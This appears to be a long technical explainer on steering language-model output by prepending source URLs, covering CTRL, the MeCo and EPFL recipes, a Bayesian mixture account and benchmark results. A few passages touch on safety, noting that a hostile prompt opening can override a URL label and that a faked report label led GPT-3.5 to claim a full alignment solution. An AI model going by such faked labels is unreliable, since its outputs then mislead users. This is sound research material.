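# Steering language model outputs with source URLs at inference

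## How a source URL becomes a control on generated text

URL steering controls the text a language model writes by putting a web address (a URL) in front of the prompt. The model then continues the prompt roughly as a page at that address might. Suppose the prompt is just "Tim Cook". After en.wikipedia.org, a model with the right training should lean towards a biography, beginning perhaps with "is the CEO of Apple". After the address of a meme site, the same prompt is more likely to lead to a pun on his surname. The example is adapted from *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, where Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) point out that the web has both kinds of page about Cook and that ordinary training doesn't distinguish between them.

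The URL acts purely as text. The model does not visit the page, and the site need not exist. Any effect has to come from training on a very large number of documents with their URLs attached. The general term for such training is metadata conditioning, where metadata is information about a document, such as its source, date or topic, that the model reads before the document itself. A model trained on documents with URLs in front of them is a URL-conditioned model. It is usually compared with a standard model, which is trained on the text alone. Gao and colleagues call URL steering "conditional inference".

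### Base models and instructions

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *CTRL*, illustrate this with a question about the capital of Australia: a well-trained model gives Canberra the highest probability, but Melbourne, Sydney and a few other cities get some too. To produce text, the software picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The probability of a whole text $x$ of $n$ tokens is the product of the steps,

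$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}),$$

where $x_{<i}$ stands for all the tokens before the $i$-th.

The model learns these probabilities during pretraining, the long first stage of training. It processes a huge body of text, mostly from the web, while the training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to give a higher probability to the token that came next. The algorithm tries to reduce the loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over tokens.

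Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues documents. Given a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, since the web has plenty of quizzes without answers. People who work with base models therefore write the opening of a document whose natural continuation is the text they want. They often put worked examples before the real question. Five-shot testing uses five examples, and zero-shot testing uses none.

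After pretraining, the chatbots most people know go through instruction tuning, which trains the model on requests paired with good responses, and often through reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that this leaves control to the last 1% of training tokens, or to interventions after training, and that instructions and data then share a single input channel. URL steering builds the control into pretraining instead, but the URL still shares that channel because it is a string of tokens at the front of the prompt.

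The main URL experiments use base models, so the URL is not an instruction to a chatbot. Gao and colleagues state that they did not study how metadata conditioning interacts with later training stages.

### The parts of a URL

A URL carries several kinds of information. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond URLs*, divide the address https://en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Metadata into three parts. The opening "https://" is nearly the same everywhere and reveals nothing about the page. The domain name, "en.wikipedia.org", identifies the site, and pages from one site usually share a format and level of quality. The path, "/wiki/Metadata", usually indicates the topic and is often a very short synopsis of the page.

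*Beyond URLs* uses "URL suffix" to mean the path, whereas Gao and colleagues use it to mean the ending of the domain name, such as "org".

### CTRL and its control codes

Steering a large general-purpose language model with source labels goes back to CTRL, a model with 1.63 billion parameters that Keskar and colleagues built at Salesforce Research. They wanted more explicit control than the wording of a prompt gives, without labeling text by hand, so they used each text's source as its label. Each source in the 140 GB of training data received a control code, such as Wikipedia for English Wikipedia, Books for Project Gutenberg, Reviews for Amazon reviews, and Horror for a Reddit forum of scary stories.

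They then cut the text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and put the code of the source at the head of every sequence, so that even a passage from the middle of a novel began with Books. With a code $c$ always in view, the model learned a conditional version of the earlier product:

$$p(x \mid c) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i \mid x_{<i}, c)$$

At inference, when the trained model is in use, the user supplies the code. In one pair of samples, both texts begin with "A knife". With the Horror code, the model went on to mention a scream and a spider, while with the Reviews code it wrote "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well."

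The URLs came from one of the sources, a collection of web pages called OpenWebText. Every sequence from this collection began with the control code Links, and each document opened with the URL from which the researchers had downloaded it, placed after the code. Links covers every site in the collection, so it gives little information about a particular page. The URL adds the site, the section, and often the date and some words from the headline. A user can also write a new URL on the same pattern to request a page that doesn't exist. Because the URL appeared only at the start of a document, the later pieces of a long article would have had the code but no URL.

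Gao and colleagues list other labels that researchers tried in the following years: dates, languages and scores for how much people would approve of the text. One practical drawback of CTRL as a general model was that it always required a code.

### The MeCo recipe

Gao and colleagues at Princeton developed the MeCo recipe, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown", to remove that drawback. Their first aim was to make training more efficient, and steering came as a second benefit. In their main experiment, a MeCo model with 1.6 billion parameters matched the average benchmark score of a standard model while using 33% less data.

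The recipe starts from the URL that web collections usually store with each document. MeCo keeps only the domain name, so a page at https://en.wikipedia.org/wiki/Bill_Gates becomes a page from en.wikipedia.org. Keeping the full URL instead made almost no difference to the average score (56.8 against 56.7). The researchers then write the domain name above the document, with a blank line between them:

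```
URL: en.wikipedia.org

[document]
```

The model reads all of this, but the loss covers the document tokens only. For a document $x$ with label $c$, training reduces

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(x_i \mid c, x_{<i}),$$

and no term rewards the model for predicting the label. The URL can therefore lower the loss in just one way, by making the document easier to predict. In preliminary runs, including the label's tokens in the loss slightly lowered later test scores.

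Two details of the data preparation matter for steering, although Gao and colleagues adopted them because they also improved the standard model. Training packs several documents into one long sequence, and MeCo blocks attention between them, so a document's tokens can draw on their own URL but not on a neighbour's. Each sequence also starts at the beginning of a document. Together, these choices keep each document's URL available to the model throughout that document's text in this phase.

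This phase takes up 90% of training. The last 10% is the cooldown, in which the model trains on ordinary documents with no URLs. The main experiment used 160 billion tokens, 144 billion with URLs and 16 billion without. The cooldown continues the same run, so the learning rate keeps decreasing on its planned schedule and the optimizer keeps its internal state. In the experiments on DCLM, the filtered web collection used as the main training data, the model had not yet seen the cooldown documents.

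### Why the cooldown is there

A model trained only on text that appears under a URL does poorly when the URL is missing. Gao and colleagues trained four versions of the 1.6-billion-parameter model and tested each on ten benchmarks, using five-shot prompts without URLs.

| Training data | Average score without URLs |
|---|---|
| Text alone (standard model) | 55.7 |
| URLs on every document | 50.3 |
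| 90% with URLs and 10% without, mixed throughout | 56.4 |
| 90% with URLs, then 10% without (MeCo) | 56.7 |

The URL-only model's loss of 5.4 points is very uneven across tasks. Its score fell from 64.8 to 37.2 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, and from 42.7 to 28.8 on ARC-Challenge, the harder of two sets of school science questions. Scores on most other tasks fell by one to five points, and the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, rose. This suggests that something specific went wrong on a few tasks when the text came in a form the model had never seen, rather than a general loss of ability. The published scores are not enough to identify the cause.

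Both ways of including some bare text repair the damage. The gap between mixing it in (56.4) and saving it for the end (56.7) deserves less weight, because each configuration was run only once. Gao and colleagues estimate the noise in the average at about 0.1 points, but they repeated only the last tenth of a standard run with different data, which probably understates how much two complete runs would differ.

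The cooldown might weaken steering, because the model trains on billions of tokens without URLs and could learn to rely on them less. Gao and colleagues did not test how strongly a URL steered the model before and after the cooldown. They compared cooldowns of 10%, 20% and 30%, but only on average benchmark scores without URLs (56.7, 56.8 and 56.2). Their steering tests use models that have already been through the cooldown, so the tests can show that some control remains, but not how much, if any, was lost.

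### The EPFL recipe

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) at EPFL solved the same problem differently in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*. They added two special tokens to the vocabulary to mark the start and end of the metadata, and placed the full URL, including its path, between them. As in MeCo, they excluded the metadata from the loss. When a document was too long for one sequence, they split it and repeated the URL at the start of each piece.

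The EPFL recipe replaces the cooldown with documents whose URL slot is empty, which make up 10% of the total and are spread evenly through training. The model therefore learns from the start to handle text without a URL, and the researchers can stop at any checkpoint and use it straight away. A document without a URL is bare text in MeCo, but in the EPFL format it begins with an opening and a closing marker with nothing between them. The researchers put this empty pair before the prompt when they test the model without a URL. One model can then give two predictions for the same prompt, with the URL and without it, and a method called guidance uses the difference between them to amplify the URL's effect.

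Fan and colleagues also trained a MeCo model but could not reproduce its gains. In five-shot tests without URLs, it averaged 46.7, the same as their standard model, while their own URL-conditioned model averaged 47.8. They list differences in data, models and test software as possible reasons. This disagreement about how much URLs speed up learning does not settle which recipe gives the user more control, since a model can respond to a URL even if its average score has not improved.

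*MAPLE* (Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos, 2026) uses another format for news articles, writing the metadata as labelled lines with the URL first, then the country and continent, followed by the title and text. *Step 3.5 Flash* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a far larger model, with 196 billion parameters, trained on text that follows a readable description of its type, language, domain and source. For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, the model was also trained to predict the description; after that, the loss covered only the text. The stated reason for adding the descriptions is more efficient training, and the paper's account of the method includes no steering test.

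### What the user types

At inference the user rebuilds the training format and puts the prompt where the document used to be. For a MeCo model the input could be:

```
URL: www.factmonster.com

The capital of Australia is
```

With an EPFL model, the user types the opening marker, the URL, the closing marker and then the prompt. With CTRL, the user types the word Links, the URL and, optionally, the first words of the text. The model then continues from the last word. The prompt can be empty. For their toxicity test, Gao and colleagues supplied only en.wikipedia.org and let the model continue from there.

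The simplest method is to use a real URL that fits the task. Gao and colleagues chose en.wikipedia.org to get less toxic text and www.factmonster.com, a trivia site, for general knowledge questions. Fan and colleagues picked a site by hand for each benchmark, such as www.wikihow.com for a test on how everyday scenes continue and a Reddit forum on social science for a test of social understanding. The researchers judged the fit themselves, and some of the matches are loose. For example, Fan and colleagues used a Reddit forum that explains things in simple terms for puzzles about what a pronoun refers to.

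A real URL that does not fit the task can be used to check whether the choice of URL matters. Gao and colleagues put boards.4chan.org, an anonymous message board known for offensive posts, before science and common-sense questions. If that address had helped as much as the trivia site, the gain would have had to come from the mere presence of a URL line. The experiment also illustrates that a user can make the output worse with a URL as easily as better.

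The URL can also be invented. Gao and colleagues designed one to suit each of their benchmarks, such as www.factquizmaster.com for a test of elementary science facts and www.socialskillsassessment.com for the test of social understanding. They did this without trial and error, to avoid tuning the addresses to the test questions. An invented address has to work differently from a real one. A model can connect "4chan" with rudeness only by having read pages from the site or text about it, because nothing in the name itself suggests rudeness. There are no such pages for factquizmaster.com, so the model has only the ordinary meaning of "fact", "quiz" and "master", plus whatever it has picked up about sites with similar names.

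All three uses need a standard model for comparison. Web pages contain many URLs in links, citations and copied text, so a model trained without URLs above its documents may still have learned something about what tends to follow en.wikipedia.org. When both models receive the same URL, the contribution of metadata conditioning is how much more the URL-conditioned model's output changes.

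## A probability account of what the URL changes

A standard model gets no label for a document's source, but the text often gives the source away. A page that opens with a name and a birth date in brackets probably comes from an encyclopedia, and one that opens with "lol no" probably comes from a forum. A model that picks up such clues predicts the next word better, because the two kinds of page continue differently. Castillo and colleagues write its prediction as an average over the possible sources:

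$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_{\text{source}} p(\text{next} \mid \text{text}, \text{source})\; p(\text{source} \mid \text{text})$$

A language model's next-token probability can be treated as an average over possible sources of the text. The token's probability under each source is weighted by the probability of that source given the text so far. Adding a URL changes the weight from $p(\text{source} \mid \text{text})$ to $p(\text{source} \mid \text{text}, \text{URL})$, so sources that fit the URL count for more.

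This description fits a domain name better than a full URL, because a URL's path may contain words that also appear on the page, which directly helps to predict them. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues found that training loss fell almost as fast with the path alone as with the full URL, which they attribute to copying.

The claim about language models is that a trained network behaves as if it held beliefs about hidden causes and updated them by the rules of probability. This goes beyond the formula, which holds for any probability distribution. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) worked this out for prompts that contain examples. They suppose that every training document follows one hidden concept, such as the usual pattern of a Wikipedia biography, which the model must infer to predict the rest. A prompt stating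 that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, followed by "Marie Curie was", lets the model infer that a nationality comes next. For an idealized model that matches its training distribution exactly, they proved that the error approaches the lowest possible value as examples accumulate, if the examples distinguish the right concept clearly enough from the others. Small networks that they trained on artificial text also learned from examples in this way.

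If the account is right, a URL matters only where the sources disagree. An encyclopedia and a forum would both usually complete "The capital of Australia is" with Canberra, so shifting probability from one source to the other changes the prediction little. Mukherjee and colleagues make the same point about other metadata, noting that a publication date could help with "Who is the president?" because the correct answer depends on the date.

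Because this account treats the output as an average over sources, it also implies that no URL can make the output less toxic than the least toxic source. Guidance, covered in a later section, can go past this limit because it exaggerates the URL's effect.

### A worked example

Take an imaginary corpus in which 20% of the text comes from an encyclopedia and 80% from a forum. A continuation is toxic 0.1% of the time in the encyclopedia and 2% of the time on the forum. Before the model has read anything, its belief about the source matches these shares, and the probability of a toxic continuation is

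$$0.2 \times 0.1\% + 0.8 \times 2\% = 1.62\%.$$

Odds make it easier to add evidence. Shares of 20% encyclopedia text and 80% forum text give odds of 1 to 4 for the encyclopedia. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the evidence occurs with encyclopedia text than with forum text. Suppose this ratio is 100 for the URL, as it would be if every encyclopedia page carried the URL and one forum page in a hundred carried it by mistake. The odds then rise to 25 to 1, a probability of 96.2%, and the toxic share falls to about 0.17%.

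If the prompt begins with an insult that is 50 times more common on the forum than in the encyclopedia, the odds of encyclopedia to forum drop from 25:1 to 1:2. The encyclopedia's probability is then one third, and the toxic share rises back to about 1.37%.

| What the model has read | Probability of encyclopedia | Probability of toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 1.62% |
| The URL | 96.2% | 0.17% |
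| The hostile opening | 0.5% | 1.99% |
| The URL and the hostile opening | 33.3% | 1.37% |

The same URL removes nearly nine tenths of the toxicity on its own, but less than a third when the hostile opening follows it. With the URL alone, the probability of an encyclopedia is 96.2%, but the 3.8% chance of a forum still accounts for almost half of the remaining toxicity. A URL that favored the encyclopedia by 1,000:1 would lower the toxicity rate to 0.11%, close to the encyclopedia's rate.

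Taking logarithms turns multiplying odds into adding. In bits (base-2 logarithms), the starting odds are −2, the URL adds 6.6 and the insult subtracts 5.6, which leaves −1. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) fitted an additive model like this to the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct while varying the number of examples in its prompt and altering its internal activations. The fitted model's predictions for settings left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with Llama's actual probabilities. This is good support for the arithmetic, though they did not test URLs. They also had to let the evidence grow more slowly than the number of examples, so ten insults would count for less than ten times as much as one.

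The worked example makes two other simplifications. It keeps the two toxicity rates fixed, although an insult at the start probably makes further insults more likely on either site. It also treats the URL and the opening as independent once the source is known.

### Evidence or settled fact

The insult could undo most of the URL's effect because the model treated the URL as evidence, which other evidence can outweigh. If a model instead treated the source as certain, only one term of the sum would remain, $p(\text{next} \mid \text{text}, \text{encyclopedia})$, and the toxic share in the example would stay at 0.1% no matter how hostile the opening was.

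Castillo and colleagues base their design on this difference. They observe that in an ordinary model, the belief about the source "belongs to whoever writes the context", and that a few sentences in the style of Reddit could shift it. Their own model receives a description of the upcoming text through a separate input that the prompt cannot alter. A later section covers their tests with conflicting text.

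URL steering has no such separation, but its training data might still lead a model to treat the URL as conclusive evidence of the source. If the labels in MeCo's training data are accurate, forum text never appears under en.wikipedia.org, so the likelihood ratio is infinite rather than 100:1. An ideal learner would then assign probability 1 to the site after reading the URL, whatever text followed.

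A URL probably only partly narrows the model's predictions. The site does not determine the kind of text, since Wikipedia, for example, has talk pages where editors argue as well as articles. The URL labels may also be wrong. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an analysis of how to use language models safely as predictors, treats a URL as "still just an observation", one that someone could have faked or mislabelled. A model that assigns some probability to mislabelling will not treat any URL as certain evidence of the source. The paper proposes keeping the training metadata as genuine as possible, making this obvious to the model, and supplying further clues in the prompt.

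A model trained to predict text may also do better if it treats a label as uncertain. *DEMix Layers* (2021) describes a network with a separate set of parameters, called an expert, for each of eight kinds of text. The network can use a single expert, or it can estimate by Bayes' rule which kinds the text resembles and weight all the experts accordingly. For Reddit text, the weights were about 80% Reddit, 11% general web text and 8% news. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts real text, was 30.6 on Reddit when the largest network used the Reddit expert alone and 28.1 when it used the weighted mixture. On eight kinds of text absent from training, the gap was wider, at 21.1 for the best single expert and 17.0 for the mixture.

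These figures measure the harm of treating a loosely fitting label as fact. They do not carry over directly to URLs, because a single network that reads the URL as text can learn how loosely to apply it.

### When the user chooses the URL

In training, the source determines both the URL and the text. At inference, the user chooses the URL, and that choice contains no information about where the prompt came from. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses the error a model makes when it ignores this kind of difference. In its example, one of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog. An expert who knows which box has the prize always opens that box, and a model is trained on records of the expert's choices. The model then picks a box at random. Because the opened box always held the prize in the records, the model assigns probability 1 to having found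 the prize, although the chance is one half.

Ortega and colleagues extend the argument to a user who picks a desired outcome and conditions the model on it. They do not discuss URLs, but URL steering is a similar case. Their correction is to treat a chosen value as an intervention, which gives no evidence about the hidden cause. Applied to a URL, this correction would return the model's belief about the source to $p(\text{source} \mid \text{text})$, and the URL would no longer steer the output. Steering therefore relies on the model mistakenly treating the chosen URL as evidence about the source.

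The mistake is harmless for style, because a user who wants encyclopedic prose gets it, but it is riskier for facts. People who write for a trivia site have usually looked up the answers, so the site's URL leads the model to continue as an informed writer would. This helps if the model learned the answer in training, but otherwise the model will probably guess in a confident tone.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* gives an example of a label changing what a generated document claims without ensuring that the claim is true. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", OpenAI's GPT-3.5 generated text stating that no single solution exists. When the title also presented the document as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the generated text stated that the report contained a full solution.

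### Pairings that training never contained

The worked example combined a likelihood ratio for the URL with another for the insult. With a false URL, a correct ratio may not exist. If forum text never occurs under en.wikipedia.org, that pairing has probability zero in the training distribution. The probability of the next token given the pairing is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

When a URL and text never appeared together in training, the network still produces a prediction, which depends on how it generalizes. It might follow only the URL or only the text. It might also treat the combination as a kind of document it did see in training, such as an encyclopedia article that quotes an abusive message. All of these are compatible with perfect prediction of the training documents, so the training loss doesn't favor any of them.

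The theory of Xie and colleagues allows for some mismatch between the prompt and the model's training text. A list of people and nationalities is unusual text, since real biographies seldom jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". In their analysis, the model still infers the right concept as long as the evidence for it outweighs the error introduced by the odd format. This assumes that the prompt is possible under the right concept. A benchmark question under a trivia site's address probably meets that assumption, because the site could have published something similar, but forum abuse under an encyclopedia's address may not.

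An invented URL such as factquizmaster.com has zero probability under every source, so Bayes' rule cannot favour any of them, and the model has only the address's wording to go on. Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name in training with a random string. When tested without URLs, the resulting model had an average benchmark score of 56.7, the same as with real names. Grouping documents from the same site was apparently enough to improve training. But a model trained on random strings could hardly respond to the words in a new address, because its labels contained no words. The benefit to training is therefore no evidence that a model will respond to invented URLs.

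### Prompts without a URL

If the user leaves out the URL, a URL-conditioned model has to infer the source from the prompt. It has been trained less on this than a standard model, because the URL identified the source during most of its training. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, tested whether this makes the model worse at inferring the source. They used an artificial language so that they would know the hidden structure of every sequence.

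Their grammar has five levels. Generation starts from a single symbol, and at each level a rule replaces every symbol with two or three symbols of the next level. The last level gives the sequence the model reads. Each level has two alternative sets of rules, so there are $2^5 = 32$ possible grammars. For every sequence, the researchers chose one set per level at random. The metadata is the list of these choices, written as five digits before the sequence. In a two-level illustration, one pair of choices leaves only four possible sequences, such as 0001 and 00101.

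The researchers trained four versions of a 12-layer network, revealing the first zero, one, three or five choices. In a random half of the sequences, they replaced all five digits with mask tokens so that every version also trained without metadata. In the other half, they masked only the digits for the choices withheld from that version. The masks kept the input length constant, and the researchers computed the loss only on the sequence and its end marker.

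When the researchers supplied the metadata at test time, the models trained with it predicted the next symbol better. Without it, all four models had nearly the same loss. They then trained simple classifiers to read the grammar choices from each model's internal activations. After a five-symbol prompt, the classifiers did no better than chance on the models trained with three or five of those choices as metadata, but notably better on the model trained without metadata. By 50 or 100 symbols, most of the gap had disappeared.

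They also gave each model the start of a sequence and checked whether its continuation was grammatical. The table shows the share of grammatical continuations when the models received no metadata at test time.

| Choices revealed in training | 5-symbol prompt | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% | 83.4% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% | 86.0% |
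| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% | 85.6% |
| Five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% | 82.4% |

The collapse at five symbols is far larger than any gain on longer prompts. With one or three choices revealed, models gained up to seven points there, but most of those scores had a spread of about two to four points. Full metadata produced no clear gain at any length.

Higuchi and colleagues explain the pattern with a version of the mixture formula. Metadata makes it easier for the model to learn how text continues under each grammar, but leaves it worse at inferring the grammar from a short prompt. When a longer prompt makes the grammar easy to infer, the model benefits from having learned each grammar better.

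One of the researchers' results doesn't fit this explanation well. The models' average loss at the fifth position is almost identical (0.8867 without metadata and 0.8866 with all of it), even though they differ so much in generation there. The researchers suggest that the harm and the benefit offset each other, but the two would have to cancel almost exactly at every position measured, which seems unlikely. The grammar check also accepts any sequence that the pooled rules of all 32 grammars can produce, so it doesn't directly test whether a model identified the right grammar. The cause of the failure on short prompts is therefore less certain than the failure itself.

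If a URL-conditioned model does poorly on a short prompt and much better once the user adds a URL, part of the improvement may come from the URL making up for a weakness that metadata training caused. Comparing its output with that of a standard model given the same prompt without a URL would show how much of the gain goes beyond making up for that weakness.

It is hard to say how far the result applies to URLs. Five digits specify a grammar completely, but Fan and colleagues point out in *URLs Help, Topics Guide* that real metadata cannot capture the full complexity of natural language. The digits are arbitrary and all 32 combinations occur in training, so the grammar has no equivalent of an invented URL with suggestive words. The researchers also did not pair sequences with false labels. They masked the metadata in half of the sequences, while the web recipes leave only about a tenth of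 the data without URLs.

The pattern is much milder in real text. The EPFL model led the standard model by 1.1 points in five-shot tests without a URL, but by only 0.2 points in zero-shot tests (46.9 against 46.7). Its average did not fall below the standard model's, so the result confirms only that the gain disappears, though Fan and colleagues take it as confirmation that the model needs a longer prompt to benefit. On WinoGrande, which tests what pronouns refer to, the URL-conditioned model went from one point ahead with five examples to 2.7 points behind with none.

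The classifier experiments in *Beyond URLs* suggest the opposite. Fan and colleagues gave their models up to the first 100 tokens of real documents, with the URL slot empty, and trained classifiers to identify the author, topic and quality from the internal activations. The standard model had the lowest accuracy on all three. However, 100 tokens is long compared with the prompts in the grammar study, and they did not test openings of five or ten tokens, the lengths at which that study's models failed.

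## Benchmark tests of factual accuracy and task format

On multiple-choice tests, a URL chosen to suit the task raises the average score of a URL-conditioned model by about half a point. Gao and colleagues tested their main 1.6-billion-parameter MeCo model on ten benchmarks with five-shot prompts, and adding invented URLs raised its average from 56.7 to 57.2. The same URLs raised the standard model's average from 55.7 to 55.8. Gao and colleagues also describe the result as a 1.5-point improvement, but that figure compares MeCo with URLs to the standard model without them, and MeCo was already a point ahead without URLs.

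### How the benchmarks produce a score

The test software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed answers, instead of having the model write one. It counts the question as correct if the right answer has the highest probability. For example, a question about the capital of Australia might list Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth as options. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the software compares the probabilities of the four names as the next words. In the multiple-choice format, the prompt also lists the options with letters, and the software compares the probabilities of the letters.

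Gao and colleagues used OLMES, a test suite that runs every task in both formats and keeps the higher score. Because some answers are likely text whatever the question is, OLMES also applies a correction chosen separately for each task. A URL can therefore raise the score only by changing which option ranks highest.

### The invented URLs

The table gives each task's URL and the scores without and with it.

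| Task | Invented URL | Standard model | MeCo model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | www.testprepportal.com | 36.1 → 36.1 | 36.3 → 36.3 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | www.sciencestudyquiz.com | 75.1 → 73.8 | 75.7 → 74.2 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | www.sciencestudyquiz.com | 42.7 → 42.4 | 44.1 → 44.6 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | www.quizsmart.com | 64.8 → 66.1 | 63.8 → 65.2 |
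| HellaSwag (how everyday scenes continue) | www.wikihowquiz.com | 66.7 → 66.6 | 67.3 → 67.6 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science facts) | www.factquizmaster.com | 46.0 → 46.2 | 51.2 → 51.6 |
| PIQA (practical physical tasks) | www.basicknowledgequiz.com | 74.3 → 73.4 | 73.4 → 73.4 |
| Social IQA (social situations) | www.socialskillsassessment.com | 54.2 → 53.5 | 52.6 → 53.2 |
| WinoGrande (what pronouns refer to) | www.testpreppractice.com | 62.0 → 62.6 | 64.2 → 66.0 |
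| TruthfulQA (popular falsehoods) | www.factcheckfun.com | 35.2 → 37.1 | 38.5 → 40.1 |
| Average | | 55.7 → 55.8 | 56.7 → 57.2 |

Seven of the MeCo model's scores rose, two stayed the same and one, ARC-Easy, fell by 1.5 points. Four of the standard model's scores rose and five fell. The URLs had a more consistent effect on the model trained with them.

Results on individual tasks give less support to the idea that URLs make a model more factual. MeCo gained 1.6 points on TruthfulQA and 1.4 on CommonsenseQA, among its largest gains, but the standard model gained 1.9 and 1.3 points on them, so metadata conditioning seems to have added nothing there. Both models lost more than a point on ARC-Easy. MeCo's advantage comes mostly from Social IQA, WinoGrande, PIQA and ARC-Challenge, where the URL helped it more, or hurt it less, than the standard model. Of these four, only ARC-Challenge mainly tests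 factual knowledge.

### Two real sites and no examples

Gao and colleagues found the largest effect when they removed the worked examples. They gave the MeCo model questions from four of the benchmarks, first without a URL and then with the URL of a message board or trivia site before the question.

| URL before the question | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
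| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| boards.4chan.org | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| www.factmonster.com | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

The trivia site's URL raised all four scores, while the message board's URL lowered them. On CommonsenseQA, the scores with the two URLs differed by 7.3 points. The effect therefore depended on which URL was used, not just on whether a URL line was present.

This experiment had no standard model for comparison, so it can't show how much of the 6.2-point gain on CommonsenseQA depends on metadata conditioning. Part of the gain may also just offset a weakness on short prompts that metadata training can cause. Fan and colleagues found signs of this weakness in the MeCo model they trained at EPFL. Without a URL, it scored 39.7 on zero-shot CommonsenseQA, against 42.3 for their standard model, but with five examples it led by 46.3 to 45.1. If the Princeton model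 had a similar deficit, two or three points of its gain from the trivia URL would only have made up for that deficit.

### Which URL produced the six-point gain

Gao and colleagues write in their introduction that factquizmaster.com, which they describe as not a real URL, can improve performance on common-knowledge tasks, and they give a 6-point rise in zero-shot commonsense question answering as the example. However, their results table lists the 6.2-point rise next to factmonster.com, which is a real site. The version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning keeps both the sentence and the table.

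The simplest explanation is that the researchers confused two similar names. In the five-shot experiment, they used factquizmaster.com for OpenBookQA and quizsmart.com for CommonsenseQA. The only published result for factquizmaster.com is therefore the rise on OpenBookQA from 51.2 to 51.6, or two more correct answers out of 500 test questions.

The error matters because an invented URL, unlike a real one, can work only through the words in its name. The evidence for that is the half-point average gain in the five-shot test. A later section covers how far steering carries over to URLs the model has never seen.

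### The EPFL tests and KoCo

Fan and colleagues tested the same idea with the EPFL recipe and real URLs. They used five-shot prompts on nine benchmarks, eight of them also in the Princeton set. In the ninth, LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage. They also trained two models with other labels in place of the URL. One used the document's topic and format, such as "Topic: Social Life, Format: Knowledge Article". The other used an educational quality score from 0 to 5 that a classifier had assigned. At test time, they matched the URL and the topic label to each task but always used "Quality Score: 5" as the quality label.

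| Label used in training and testing | Average without label | Average with label | CommonsenseQA without | CommonsenseQA with | Mean change on the other eight tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| URL | 47.8 | 48.3 | 46.8 | 47.7 | +0.4 |
| Topic and format | 46.7 | 47.5 | 42.6 | 46.0 | +0.5 |
| Quality score | 46.6 | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.3 | 0.0 |

Adding the URL raised the score by half a point, which matches the Princeton result. Scores rose on seven tasks, fell on one and stayed the same on one. The topic model gained more from its label, but it started lower and still scored below the URL model without a URL.

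CommonsenseQA accounts for much of the gain from the topic and quality labels. The standard model scored 45.1 on this task, well above the topic and quality models without their labels. Adding the label brought the topic model slightly above the standard model and the quality model almost level with it. This recovery accounts for nearly all of the improvement in the quality model's average score, so the quality label mostly reversed a loss that came with the training method. The URL model had no such deficit on CommonsenseQA, so its gain is harder to explain as a recovery.

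The URL model's largest gain was on LAMBADA, from 30.8 to 32.5, with the address of wikiHow, a site of practical instructions. LAMBADA's passages come from novels, so wikiHow is an odd match. The gain is no larger than the difference between training runs. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues trained the URL model with three random seeds, and it averaged 32.4 on LAMBADA without any URL in the prompt. The wikiHow address may have made up for a low score in one run and may not help in others.

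Results from the three seeds support the EPFL recipe as a training method. The URL models averaged 47.7 over all nine tasks, compared with 46.7 for a single standard run. Fan and colleagues tested neither their standard model nor their copy of MeCo, which had not reproduced the Princeton pretraining gain, with URLs in the prompt. Their result supports the general claim that URL-conditioned models score slightly higher with a fitting URL, but without those tests it can't show how much of the effect requires URL training.

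*KoCo* (2026) compares structured labels with URLs at test time. The KoCo method labels each document by source and content. For LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, the researchers used labels such as "Source: Academic; Content: Pedagogical". On five tasks, labels suited to the task raised the KoCo model's average by 0.97 points, and invented URLs raised a MeCo model's average by 0.54. The researchers conclude that structured labels control output more effectively than URLs.

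That conclusion is plausible, and the EPFL topic labels also support it, but a difference of 0.43 points between two separately trained models is weak evidence. The comparison may also put MeCo at a disadvantage, because the researchers took their URLs from the Princeton list, which covers only two of the five tasks, Social IQA and TruthfulQA. For the other three, they would have had to reuse a URL meant for another task or invent one.

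### How much of this could be chance

If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its score, a measure of how far the score would typically move with a different sample of questions, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

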